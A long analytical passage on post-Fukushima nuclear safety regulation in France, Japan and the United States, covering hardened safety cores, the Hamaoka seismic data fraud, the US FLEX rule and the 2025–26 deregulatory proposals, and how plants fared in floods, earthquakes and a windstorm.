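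EDF's *Rapport annuel sur la mise en œuvre des prescriptions du 4e réexamen* (2026) describes several technical problems. At some sites, trouble drilling wells or getting enough water from them delayed improvements to the used-fuel pools that depend on the same source. EDF is redesigning a tornado shield for a water tank after the first one proved difficult to assemble and lift. At Blayais in 2024, EDF found defects in supports for the cables that carry the core's power and control signals at reactors 1 and 2. Calculations showed the supports would still withstand the ordinary safe shutdown earthquake. EDF has since brought reactor 1 up to the extreme level, and work at reactor 2 was continuing at the time of the report.

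EDF met all 105 requirements due at the 900-megawatt reactors in 2025. The remaining deadlines run to 2036 for those reactors and 2040 for the 1,300-megawatt ones, where the first major outage began at Paluel on 2 January 2026. These deadlines cover the whole safety review, so the last of them may not concern the core. ASNR, the authority formed when ASN merged with IRSN in 2025, expects the review to complete the core's deployment. Some French reactors will therefore probably wait more than 20 years after Fukushima for the full set of equipment.

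EDF expects its post-Fukushima modifications to cost about €9.4 billion in 2022 prices, according to *La maintenance du parc électronucléaire d'EDF en France* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. That is about €165 million for each of the 57 reactors operating in January 2025, towards the upper end of the European Commission's 2012 estimate of €30 million to €200 million per reactor.

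The Cour des comptes found that no other country had adopted the hardened core, and European regulators had disagreed since 2012 about the principle and its extent. German and Swiss plants had protected backup systems before 2011, so France is less of an exception than this implies. France differs in having required them across a large existing fleet, with a common level of protection above the design basis.

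### Japan's rules of July 2013

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which does not belong to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The NRA's new rules came into force in July 2013 and applied to existing plants as well as new ones, so a reactor could no longer run for 40 years on its original tsunami estimate.

Japanese operators must now set a design earthquake and a design tsunami for each site using current knowledge, and the NRA reviews both. The tsunami must be larger than any on record for the site. Buildings important to safety may not stand on an active fault, which generally means one that may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. The rules also cover volcanoes, tornadoes and forest fires. Whatever causes an accident, plants need backup power and backup means of lowering the reactor's pressure, injecting water and protecting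 the containment.

The 2011 tsunami reached about 13 metres at the Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima Daiichi. Before unit 2 restarted in October 2024, the operator raised the plant's design tsunami to 23.1 metres and built a seawall that rises 29 metres above sea level.

A month later, the NRA refused an application for the first time under the new rules, because the Japan Atomic Power Company could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor building of Tsuruga 2. The uncertainty counted against the operator, whereas in 2008 TEPCO had postponed protection after doubting its own calculation of a 15-metre tsunami. This may be the most important change in how Japan judges hazards, since evidence about rare events is almost always incomplete.

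### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

The review process still depends on operators to supply honest calculations. The Hamaoka plant stands in the area where seismologists expect a major earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast. Its operator, Chubu Electric Power, had strengthened the plant voluntarily before 2011, and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart units 3 and 4. In September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA accepted 1,200 gal (1,200 cm/s², or about 1.2 g) as a reasonable maximum for shaking at the site, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

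Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to their average. Its staff had actually generated many sets of 20 and picked among them, at least 105 times between 2012 and the 2021 financial year. In at least three cases, they chose a wave first and then adjusted the other 19 to make it look average, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*.

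A hypothetical example shows why the second method could cause a larger error. If the waves vary in strength with a standard deviation of 20%, the average of 20 waves varies by only about 4.5%, so even the weakest of 100 sets of 20 would typically be only about 11% below the true average. Staff who choose the wave first can take one that is 30% too weak, since about one wave in 15 is at least that weak. The true average would then be about 1.43 times the reported level. A core built with the French 50% margin would just cover an error of that size, but a plant built only to the reported level would not.

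The NRA learned of the manipulation from an outside source in February 2025. Whistleblowers inside the company had reported it several times since 2018, but nobody had acted. Lawyers who investigated found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). They could not reach a conclusion on the other 17 because records were missing. Staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News's *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

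In September 2026 Chubu withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. If the company applies again, the review will start over. An NRA official said the application's content "can't be trusted" (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric in Tough Spot after N-Plant Data Fraud*). On 1 December Japanese media reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the violation in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely before the end of the year (张 2026, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*).

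The NRA had no penalty for false filings and considers such misconduct technically difficult to detect, according to Kyodo News' *Japan nuclear regulator eyes penalties for false reactor restart filings*. In May 2026 it proposed penalties and a requirement that operators keep records of how they prepare their documents. Without these records, a reviewer who sees only the final 20 waves cannot tell how many others the staff discarded. A regulator could go further by generating the waves itself or setting the selection procedure before anyone runs the simulations.

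### A separate facility against attack

Japan's rules also require a "specialised safety facility" in case of deliberate attack. Staff there must be able to cool the reactor remotely if an aircraft or terrorists have destroyed the main control room. The facility might be just as useful if a fire or flood disabled the control room.

The original deadline for anti-terrorism facilities was five years after the NRA approved a plant's construction plan. Reactors at Sendai and Mihama had to stop because their facilities were late, according to Jiji Press's *テロ対策施設の設置期限延長*. Aliyeva reports in *Japan extends deadline for nuclear anti-terror facilities* that only one of 12 reactors had met the deadline. In April 2026 the NRA agreed to count the five years from when a reactor enters commercial operation instead, and it had approved the change by August.

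TEPCO restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in January 2026 with its anti-attack facility unfinished, and in April it became the company's first reactor to return to commercial operation since the accident. The old deadline of September 2029 would have allowed about three and a half years of operation without the facility, and the new deadline of April 2031 allows five. At unit 7, the contractor has asked for more than one additional year to finish that unit's facility, partly because of labour shortages, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*.

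Supporters called the new timetable more realistic, while critics wanted operators to finish the facilities before restarting their reactors. The critics have a good argument, because an attacker can choose to strike before a facility is finished. But the facility is a backup to other systems, and a rule that nearly every operator breaks has little force. The NRA could have kept more pressure on operators by granting extensions reactor by reactor and requiring extra security in the meantime.

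### Design extension conditions

The French and Japanese requirements cover what the IAEA calls design extension conditions, which are accidents more severe than those in the design basis, or with more failures, that designers must still take into account. Designers may make realistic assumptions instead of the cautious ones used for the design basis, but they must keep releases within acceptable limits. The IAEA divides these conditions into accidents in which the fuel stays largely intact and accidents in which the core melts. This category is similar to the "extended design-basis" one that the American task force proposed and the Commission did not adopt.

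The category changes what an engineer has to do about a station blackout. In a traditional design, the engineer shows that the plant survives the loss of the grid, assuming that one emergency generator also fails. If every generator fails, the event is beyond the design basis and the engineer need not show anything. Once the loss of every generator is a design extension condition, the engineer has to:

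1. calculate how long the fuel would last
2. provide equipment that can act within that time
3. show that the equipment works in the conditions the accident would create

Inspectors can then check the equipment against a requirement, which American inspectors could not do with the voluntary measures of the 1990s.

The idea of a hardened core also guides the design of new reactors. ASN noted that the original design of Flamanville 3, which was under construction in 2014, already covered some of the situations for which older plants needed a hardened core. It is easier to include such protection in a new design than for EDF to fit pumps and pipes into a plant from the 1980s.

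The term "beyond design basis" can therefore mislead, because a blackout may be outside a plant's design basis even if its designers have prepared for it thoroughly.

### Installed and portable protection compared

| | Installed equipment | Portable equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in an accident | Minutes, if it starts as intended | Hours, such as the 12 that the French force needs to reach Tricastin |
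| Robustness | Built to a stated hazard level and cannot move | Can be stored out of reach, but needs open routes and intact connection points |
| Cost | High, because of construction inside existing plants | Lower, because ordinary commercial equipment is often enough |
| Dependence on people | Few to start it, many to install and maintain it | A trained crew on the spot |
| Time to introduce | Nine years for the French diesels | About a year for the French force to be able to intervene |

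The cost comparison is approximate because the French total includes mobile equipment and flood protection, while the American estimate for the permanent FLEX rule excludes the equipment. The last row in the table supports portable equipment more strongly than people usually recognise, because a plant that waits nine years for an excellent generator gets no benefit from it during those years. France sensibly added stopgap generators and the response force first.

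Installed equipment also depends on people. Nobody needs to tow it into place, but somebody has to find faults such as a defective cable support before an earthquake occurs. A portable pump is easier to inspect and replace.

The strongest reason to have both installed and portable systems is that they tend to fail for different causes. If an installed system fails 5% of the time and a portable one 10%, and the failures are independent, both fail 0.5% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that a single event defeats both, for example by drowning the generator and cutting the road, the total rises to about 2.5%. Halving the portable system's failure rate would then reduce the total only to about 2.2%, so reducing the risk of a shared failure would be more useful. In France this means placing generators and connection points where an extreme flood cannot reach them and planning access to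 a flooded site.

### A new edge

Any fixed list of design extension conditions also leaves out more extreme events. A plant built to withstand a 20,000-year earthquake may fail in a 50,000-year one. Pietrangelo made this argument to the American commissioners in 2014, and it applies to the French hardened core as much as to the old design basis.

The French list covers six kinds of natural hazard, limited in size, and leaves deliberate attack to other parts of the safety review. The new equipment also has to work only for a period that EDF defines. A list can discourage people from looking further, because a plant that already meets it needs no more work, as happened with Japan's earthquake levels after 2006.

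ASN anticipated part of this problem and required EDF to explain how it would manage an accident that outlasted the core's planned running time. By June 2015 EDF also had to identify which situations beyond those on the list the core and the response force could still handle. This analysis can show whether the plant's protection fails gradually or all at once, though it cannot remove the edge. The two situations without a stated cause also help, because EDF has to prepare for losing the heat sink even from a cause nobody has foreseen. But engineers can still build the pumps and generators to withstand hazards only up to a stated level.

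Between the third and fourth safety reviews, the number of components that EDF classes as important for protection against radiological risk rose from 8,000 to 17,300 at a 900-megawatt reactor. The hardened core accounts for 2,500 of the 17,300, and protection against hazards for 8,500. EDF's internal safety inspectorate has warned that staff may struggle to master the accumulated rules and so respond less well to unexpected events. ASNR told the Cour des comptes that it shared this concern, and it plans to decide in June 2027 on a simpler method for the operating rules.

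## US hazard re-evaluations and the rules of 2019 and 2026

On 12 March 2012, the same day as the FLEX order, the NRC asked operators for information about the floods and earthquakes that could strike their plants. The staff used orders for improvements they thought every plant needed, and requests for information where they first had to find out whether a particular site needed improvement. The NRC can use an operator's answers to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, but the request itself does not require operators to change their plants.

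The request carried out the first part of the task force's Recommendation 2, the recalculation of both hazards. In 2019, however, the NRC decided not to include readiness for the new levels in its permanent rule. In 2025 and 2026 it reconsidered several other requirements for rare events.

### Recalculating floods and earthquakes

Operators first had to walk through their plants and check the existing protection. They then had to recalculate the hazards, even for plants from the 1970s, using the methods the NRC was applying to new reactors.

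A higher result did not necessarily mean that the old protection was inadequate, because it could reflect better knowledge, a changed river or more cautious assumptions. Since 1971, American rules have required a margin above the worst recorded event. The NRC explained in 2019 that engineers had traditionally supplied this margin for floods through cautious assumptions inside the calculation, rather than by adding a fixed height to the result. If an engineer assumes 20% too much rain, 10% too much run-off and 10% too little room in the river channel, and the effects multiply, the result is about 45% too high. Another engineer who makes different cautious choices may get a noticeably different level for the same river.

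The recalculation also overlapped with the work on FLEX, and in November 2014 the staff asked the Commission how to combine the two programmes. In March 2015 the Commission told the staff to use more realistic assumptions when judging what the new levels meant for operating plants. It also told them to remove unnecessary caution and look for places where there was too little.

This was sensible, since an exaggerated flood level can divert money from more serious dangers. But people tend to look harder for errors in a result they dislike, as TEPCO did with its 15-metre tsunami calculation. The instruction to look for errors in both directions was therefore important, although it is much easier to find an excessive assumption in a model than a hazard the model omits.

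The effect of the new hazard levels varied widely between plants, according to comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule. Two cost estimates give some indication of the overall scale. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* gives a one-time cost of about $128 million for a draft of the rule that would have required operators to prepare for the new levels, with most of the money going to that requirement. That is roughly $2 million for each of about 65 sites, compared with $110,000 a site for the adopted rule, which left the requirement out.

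At an average of $2 million, most plants would probably have needed new procedures, temporary barriers or some equipment moved, and a few would have needed larger work. The average is much lower than EDF's €165 million per reactor, though the French programme covers much more than floods and earthquakes. The American estimate was also for only a "reasonable" level of protection, and the draft warned that more protection could cost substantially more.

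By 2019, operators had also upgraded their communications equipment and installed the means to estimate the radiation dose from several damaged reactors or fuel pools at once. They had used timed drills or walk-throughs to check that staff at every operating plant could finish the urgent FLEX tasks in time.

### From the proposal of 2015 to the rule of 2019

In November 2015 the NRC proposed to turn its post-Fukushima orders into a permanent regulation, section 50.155 of the federal code. It received 20 submissions containing 185 comments. On 24 January 2019 the Commission approved the final text, which omitted many of the proposed duties. The rule took effect that September.

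| Subject | Proposal of 2015 | Rule of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluated floods and earthquakes | FLEX plans must work at the new levels | No requirement to use the new levels |
| Staffing and communications | Required | Left to guidance |
| Drills | A first drill within four years, then one every eight | Left to guidance, which keeps the eight years |
| Command structure | Defined roles and authority | No specific requirement |
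| Emergency procedures | Operators must integrate the separate sets | Left to guidance |
| Dose from several reactors or pools | Operators must be able to estimate it | Voluntary |
| Training | Required, with a formal method | Required, with the method left to guidance |

The rule keeps the FLEX order's central duty to cope without alternating current for as long as necessary. Operators must also have enough equipment, give it reasonable protection, train their staff and monitor the water level in their fuel pools.

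Operators may change their plans without prior NRC approval, as long as they keep records showing that the new version complies. Some commenters wanted the NRC to approve in advance any change that made a plan less effective. The NRC replied that many changes have both benefits and drawbacks. A larger pump, for example, delivers more water but uses fuel faster. Inspectors can find a bad change later, but they might not find it before the next flood.

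The eight-year interval between drills also drew criticism. One commenter asked for a drill at least every three years and warned that skills would steadily decline between drills. If 8% of a plant's staff left each year, about half of those who took part in one drill would be gone before the next. The NRC kept the eight-year interval, partly because it lets operators combine these drills with other emergency drills.

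In 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the NRC to adopt the task force's minimum times of 8 and 72 hours. The NRC declared the petition resolved in 2019, although the rule contains neither number. Another commenter wanted the rule to at least keep the order's three phases, so that inspectors would have something definite to check. The NRC refused because future reactors might not need all three.

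### Why the backfitting test removed so much

Under the backfitting test, the NRC must show that a new requirement would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost, unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection.

The staff's 2015 proposal included many measures that operators were already taking under the guidance for the FLEX order. The NRC later assessed the measures individually and concluded that the order provided adequate protection without them, and that making them requirements would not substantially increase safety because the guidance already covered them.

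Comparing a rule only with present practice leaves out the benefit of preventing plants from abandoning that practice. As a simplified example, suppose regular drills reduce the chance that a FLEX plan fails from 10% to 6%. If every plant already holds drills, a rule requiring them leaves the chance at 6%, so its calculated benefit is zero and even a small cost outweighs it. Without the rule, though, plants could later stop holding drills, and the chance would return to 10%.

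The risk is limited for most items in the table, because an operator that abandons the guidance still has to show that its plans work. It is greater for the dose estimates, which operators have only promised to maintain. The NRC considered accidents that release radiation from several sources at once too rare for a requirement to bring much benefit, and it relied on FLEX to make them rarer still. But Fukushima was such an accident, and the task force had criticised the NRC's reliance on voluntary measures.

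### The disputed flood and earthquake levels

The most important deletion concerned the re-evaluated hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *SRM-M190124A* (2019) attributes the views of the Commission to Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright. Svinicki, who was chairman by then, had voted against every part of Recommendation 1 in 2014. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns published separate views.

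The majority's reasoning went as follows:

1. The FLEX order was necessary for adequate protection because an extreme natural event might defeat a plant's ordinary defences.
2. It did not follow that existing plants had to protect themselves against a larger design flood or earthquake. The criterion of 1971 already set the level needed for adequate protection.
3. Methods for new reactors showed what a new application would need. A higher result did not prove that an old plant fell short, because the old calculation had its own cautious assumptions.
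4. A general duty to use the new levels would therefore be a backfit that the NRC had not justified. It could still impose changes on individual plants through the review that began with the 2012 request.

Under the final text, operators must protect FLEX equipment against natural events "equivalent in magnitude" to those assumed for the plant's design basis. Commenters had asked the NRC to move the original duty to another paragraph and allow more flexible ways of meeting it, but the NRC went further and removed it.

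The draft that the staff sent to the commissioners in 2016 had reached the opposite legal conclusion. It kept the duty in its own paragraph and stated that the rule's provisions were not backfits. A marked-up copy with the initials SGB, apparently Burns's, leaves that paragraph in place but appears to change the reason for the eight-year interval for drills. The staff had wanted to save resources for activities of "greater importance" to safety, and the edit refers instead to more likely scenarios. The correction is useful because an unlikely event can still be the most important one to prepare for.

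Suppose a plant was designed for a flood of 3 metres, a new calculation gives 4.2 metres, and the operator keeps its portable pumps in a shed at 3.5 metres. The shed would comply with the rule, but a 4-metre flood would submerge both the installed pumps and the portable ones needed to replace them.

The majority could answer that a real operator with such a shed would probably move the pumps. The industry's guide includes a method for checking plans against the new levels, and the NRC was still reviewing the results plant by plant. Reviewing plants individually also suits a problem that varies so much between sites. If the NRC used these reviews to require changes wherever they were needed, the sentence missing from the rule would make little practical difference.

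But the majority's reasoning fits poorly with the purpose of the order. FLEX exists because the design basis may be wrong, yet under the rule that same design basis determines how well operators must protect the equipment. The duty would also have been cheap by nuclear standards, at about $2 million a site. The 2016 draft was the better rule on engineering grounds. The legal question is closer, because the backfitting test does not let the NRC impose a measure merely because it is sensible and affordable.

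### Hazards that change after the review

The task force had recommended that operators repeat their hazard calculations every ten years, but the 2019 rule does not require this. Once the review of the 2012 answers ends, the NRC's staff are mainly responsible for noticing new information and deciding whether it justifies action at a particular plant. European plants do this through safety reviews every ten years.

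Climate change makes this difference more important. Suppose a coastal plant's design level has a return period of 1,000 years, and flood levels become ten times rarer with each extra half metre of height. If the sea rises by 30 centimetres, water reaches the design level about four times as often, or once every 250 years on average. The chance of at least one exceedance in 40 years rises from 3.9% to about 15%, even though the original estimate was correct.

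Longer operation increases a plant's total flood risk even if the hazard stays constant. The chance that water will exceed a 1,000-year level is 7.7% over 80 years, about twice the chance over 40. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to lengthen the terms of renewed licences and simplify applications for them. The benefits of running a sound plant for longer may well outweigh the added risk, but the longer a plant runs, the more important it is to update the original hazard estimate.

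### An expiry date for the aircraft rule

Since 2009, section 50.150 has required American designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a deliberate crash by a large commercial aircraft. The rule is meant to make designers include features that would reduce the need for operators to act after an impact, but it does not make the crash part of the design basis.

On 3 December 2025 the NRC published a rule adding expiry dates to several of its regulations, including this one, in response to Executive Order 14270, in which President Trump had told energy agencies to set such dates. The NRC used a fast procedure for changes it considers uncontroversial, under which a rule takes effect automatically unless somebody raises a serious objection. Six of the 15 submissions objected to the aircraft provision, so in January 2026 the NRC withdrew that part and let the rest take effect (Nuclear Regulatory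 Commission, 2026).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered the objections but adopted the provision. Under the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), which took effect on 8 April, the aircraft rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it. Each extension can last up to five years and must follow a public consultation on costs and benefits.

The objections came from three private citizens, agencies of the states of Nevada and New York, and the Institute for Policy Integrity. Several argued that the rule was meant to give more than the minimum protection, so removing it could weaken safety. The NRC answered that it had never considered the rule necessary for adequate protection. It also pointed to tighter airport security and stronger cockpit doors, which make a hijacked airliner less likely to reach a reactor.

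Others objected that the NRC was treating section 50.155 as a substitute for the aircraft rule. Part of that section requires plants to have guidelines for coping with the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. The guidelines grew out of measures ordered after the attacks of 2001 and cover aircraft crashes. The NRC acknowledged that the two rules had "slightly different objectives", but the difference seems larger than that. The aircraft rule encourages designers to include a thick wall or a distant backup pump at the drawing stage, when adding one is relatively cheap. The guidelines cover what staff should do with hoses and portable pumps after a crash, when some of them may be injured and part of the plant may be on fire.

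The cost argument is more balanced. In 2009 the NRC expected the rule to apply mostly to large reactors with robust containments, so the main expense was the assessment. Developers now propose smaller reactors, some without that kind of containment, and the NRC expects that protecting them against aircraft would cost much more. It argues that they can often cool themselves without pumps, are smaller targets and may be less likely to release radioactive material violently. Where that is true, a heavy structure might add little safety. But some of the extra cost arises because these buildings would be less protective, which is a reason to keep assessing the aircraft danger for each design.

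The NRC agreed with commenters that it needed a full cost-benefit analysis and promised one before removing the rule, but it already expects that the costs will not justify the benefits. It also stated that it had no discretion over whether to issue a sunset rule, although by its own account the president's order exempted the category of regulations that included the aircraft regulation. The NRC included this regulation because it considered it outdated and within the order's "spirit and intent".

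The NRC normally has to show a substantial gain in safety before it can add a requirement for existing plants. Because this requirement has an expiry date, it ends unless the NRC decides to keep it.

Plants that have already made the assessment will keep the resulting features in their licensing documents. After the rule lapses, operators could change those features under section 50.59, which allows some changes without prior approval. In April the NRC cited this procedure as a safeguard. In July it proposed to let operators use calculated frequencies of core damage and large releases to show that a change under section 50.59 adds no more than a minimal risk. These frequencies are of little help with a deliberate crash, because nobody can reliably calculate how often one would occur.

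### The security proposal of June 2026

On 23 June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to revise its rules on the physical protection of nuclear plants. The agency's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) describes a change from detailed instructions to performance-based standards that focus on "credible risks". The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The public had 30 days to comment.

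The Union of Concerned Scientists said the proposal would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorists, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Its physicist Edwin Lyman was still objecting in September. In an article for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026), he accused the agency of having forgotten them.

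Performance-based security rules are not necessarily weaker. A plant that can stop an attack with better sensors should not have to keep an obsolete fence because a regulation mentions one. But the rules depend on which attacks the regulator considers credible, and there is no equivalent of a flood record for attacks. Before 2001, crashing hijacked airliners into buildings would have seemed far-fetched to most people. The equipment that American plants bought after the 2001 attacks later became the starting point for FLEX, so deciding which attacks to prepare for can also affect how well a plant copes with accidents.

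### Defining a design basis event

The federal code uses the term "design basis event" to determine which equipment in an American nuclear plant must meet the strictest standards, but it defines the term only for electrical equipment. It has no general definition of "design basis event" or "beyond design basis event." Engineers have relied on a list of events in the NRC's review manual, which the agency wrote with large water-cooled reactors in mind.

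On 1 July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed definitions of both terms in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal carries out Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The thresholds would be in a separate guide, DG-1454, rather than in the regulation, and applicants could justify a different approach without an exemption.

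The guide would sort events mainly by the frequency of the initiating event (the failure or hazard that starts an accident), but also by qualitative criteria. Frequent events would belong to the design basis. Rarer ones would be beyond-design-basis events, for which engineers could use less cautious calculations and lower-grade equipment. Events that are not credible could be excluded.

This resembles the task force's Recommendation 1, which the Commission declined to adopt even in reduced form in 2014. But the task force wanted to prepare for the unexpected, while the NRC now lists reducing unnecessary caution among the main benefits. The agency's *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC expects the whole package, which covers much more than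 these definitions, to save it and the industry $1.86 billion.

The agency chose to sort by initiating events because sorting by complete accident sequences would usually need a full risk assessment, which its older licensing rules do not require. The simpler method can give a misleading ranking when one event disables several defences. The figures below are invented, for a plant whose emergency generators would all be under water in an extreme flood.

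| | Loss of the grid | Extreme flood that also cuts the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the initiating event | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all emergency generators then fail | 1 in 100,000 | Certain |
| Yearly chance of a station blackout | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The loss of the grid is 500 times more frequent than the flood as an initiating event, but the flood is 200 times more dangerous when the two are compared by the blackout that follows. A good analyst would notice this, and the guide's qualitative criteria may help. The NRC would also still choose the flood level for equipment separately. But a designer who sorts events only by how often they start could put the most serious one in the less demanding category.

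Thresholds for very rare events are also difficult to base on data. If nobody has seen an event in n years, its yearly chance could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Sixty-five sites that had each gone 50 years without an extreme flood would give 3,250 site-years, enough to support an upper limit of only about 1 in 1,100 a year. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 site-years. Engineers have to supplement the data with models, and the disagreement over Fukushima's tsunami arose in the modelling.

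The NRC replies that it already uses such thresholds in areas including high winds, flooding and earthquakes. The guides it cites as examples cover tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes, but not floods.

The definitions would be compulsory only for applications submitted at least 180 days after a final rule took effect. Existing operators could adopt them, and presumably would do so mainly where they expected to save work. For both groups, the proposal would not change the treatment of beyond-design-basis events that a regulation specifically addresses. The NRC gives station blackout as an example, and the same reasoning should protect section 50.155. Events that no regulation names could drop out of consideration, and these are also the events designers are most likely to overlook.

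Under the package, applicants could also depart from the general design criteria without an exemption. One of these criteria covers natural hazards, and the Commission's majority treated it in 2019 as the measure of adequate protection. The executive order also told the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design after construction has begun. Builders need stable requirements, and late changes are expensive. But such thresholds may make it harder for a regulator to act if it learns halfway through construction that a larger flood is possible, even though changes are still easier then than after the plant starts running.

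### How much had taken effect by October 2026

| Change | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expiry date for the aircraft rule | Final, with the rule due to lapse on 8 April 2027 unless extended |
| Security rules | Proposed on 23 June 2026 |
| Definitions of design basis and beyond design basis events | Proposed on 1 July 2026, with 45 days for comments after publication |

The NRC adopted a different rule, on reusing military and Energy Department test data, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since the 2025 order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. This suggests the July proposal was not yet final.

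The agency is also losing staff, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". A general rule binds every plant even if nobody at the agency is paying attention to it, but the case-by-case backfitting the NRC chose in 2019 requires staff who can recognise that a new flood study is important, defend it against the operator's experts and show that the safety gain justifies the cost.

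## How the new protections fared against other events, 2011 to 2026

Since 2011, nuclear plants have come through a three-month river flood, an earthquake above the design basis, a severe windstorm and a war. The flood and the earthquake hit American plants within six months of Fukushima, before operators had installed anything in response, so they tested only the older protections. The windstorm at Duane Arnold in Iowa and the war around Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine affected plants that already had portable equipment added after 2011. As far as public reports show, neither plant has needed that equipment to cool a reactor, because the fixed diesel generators kept running.

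### A flood and an earthquake in the summer of 2011

In September 2009, NRC inspectors asked staff at Fort Calhoun, a single-reactor plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, to demonstrate their flood procedure. It called for stacking sandbags on top of the floodgates to keep out water up to 1,014 feet (309 metres) above sea level. The staff could not do this because, according to the NRC, the tops of the gates were too narrow to hold enough sandbags against 4 feet (1.2 metres) of water.

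The operator disputed the NRC's estimate of the risk, but its own estimates were still high. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC In Action* reports them as a 19% chance of a core meltdown in a flood slightly above 1,010 feet and a 23.9% chance in a flood between 1,010.8 and 1,014 feet. Plant staff then bought more portable pumps, made new flood plates and checked their sandbagging equipment.

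The Missouri flooded less than two years later, from late May to September 2011. The operator called it the longest flood at any American nuclear plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The river stayed below 1,014 feet, so the plant was supposed to withstand it. The operator also put up temporary water-filled barriers (World Nuclear News, *US plants on flood alert*, 2011). The alert lasted 84 days.

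The pumps and plates were there because an inspector had asked for a demonstration, not because of Blayais or Fukushima. This is evidence that ordinary inspection is useful, particularly when staff have to carry out a procedure instead of reading it. The voluntary searches of the 1990s had not found this weakness.

The flood tested the plant's barriers much more than its cooling systems. The reactor had shut down for refuelling on 9 April, so by the time of the alert it was producing roughly a tenth of the heat it had produced an hour after shutdown. The plant withstood the flood, but the NRC kept it under special oversight from December 2011 to March 2015, partly because of the flood and partly because of much older technical problems.

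Fort Calhoun was still on flood alert on 23 August 2011, when a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 18 kilometres from the North Anna plant in Virginia. Both reactors lost grid power and shut down automatically. Four diesel generators started, according to World Nuclear News' *Minimal earthquake damage at North Anna*, and grid power returned a few hours later. A generator also had a coolant leak, according to the official notice reproduced by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy.

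The operator, Dominion, confirmed that the shaking had exceeded the design-basis earthquake. On 26 August it declared all the safety equipment at both reactors inoperable, a legal status that the rules required until inspections were complete. Inspectors found that the equipment had survived, and NRC's *The North Anna Earthquake* (2012) reports no damage to it. The agency approved the restart on 11 November, 80 days after the earthquake.

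The earthquake at North Anna supports the task force's view, published six weeks earlier, that qualified equipment can survive shaking above its design level. The margin came from the original design, since no revision had yet changed the plant and the NRC's review of earthquake estimates, open since 2005, had not led to any requirement. The earthquake was moderate and grid power returned within hours, so it is weak evidence of how the plant would cope with a much stronger one.

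### The windstorm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a long-lived storm with strong straight-line winds, crossed the Duane Arnold plant. Its single boiling-water reactor, similar in type to those at Fukushima Daiichi, was running at 82% power. Winds stayed above 80 miles (129 kilometres) an hour for more than 20 minutes and may have peaked near 130 miles (209 kilometres) an hour. They damaged all six power lines to the site.

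*Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (Hunter, 2021) reconstructs the event for the NRC. At 12:35 a disturbance on the grid started both emergency diesel generators. The grid failed 14 minutes later, the reactor shut down, and the generators took over. A steam-driven pump kept the reactor supplied with water. Grid power returned to the safety equipment about 25 hours after the grid failed.

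The most serious problem came about ten hours after the storm, when debris the wind had blown into the river clogged one of the two strainers protecting the generators' cooling supply. The flow to one generator fell by about a quarter. Operators opened a bypass around the strainer, and the generator ran normally on unstrained water. Debris also built up in the other strainer, but not enough to require a bypass.

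Duane Arnold's generators powered the pumps that supplied them with cooling water, so if either had failed, the other would have stopped. The plant had the same vulnerability to debris that French engineers had found at all their sites after Blayais, and a short outage would not have revealed it.

Duane Arnold's design basis covered the loss of the grid, and the buildings that housed its safety equipment suffered only minor damage. But the industry's guide to FLEX had excluded extreme straight-line winds on the grounds that they were a minor cause of a combined loss of power and heat sink. At Duane Arnold, such a wind cut off grid power and threatened the cooling water on the same day. If both strainers had clogged and operators had been unable to bypass them, the plant could have reached the combined loss that FLEX was designed for.

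The storm also damaged the building that held the FLEX equipment. The equipment was unharmed, according to the NRC (2021). Staff discussed moving it into position once the storm had passed but decided against it, so the event tested its storage but not its use.

Hunter estimated how much the equipment would have helped. He treated the storm and the failures that occurred as certain, and calculated the chance that further equipment failures would have damaged the core.

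| Assumption | Chance of core damage, given the storm |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 8 in 10,000 |
| No help from FLEX | 78 in 10,000 |
| FLEX machines fail 10 times as often as installed ones, instead of 3 times | 12 in 10,000 |
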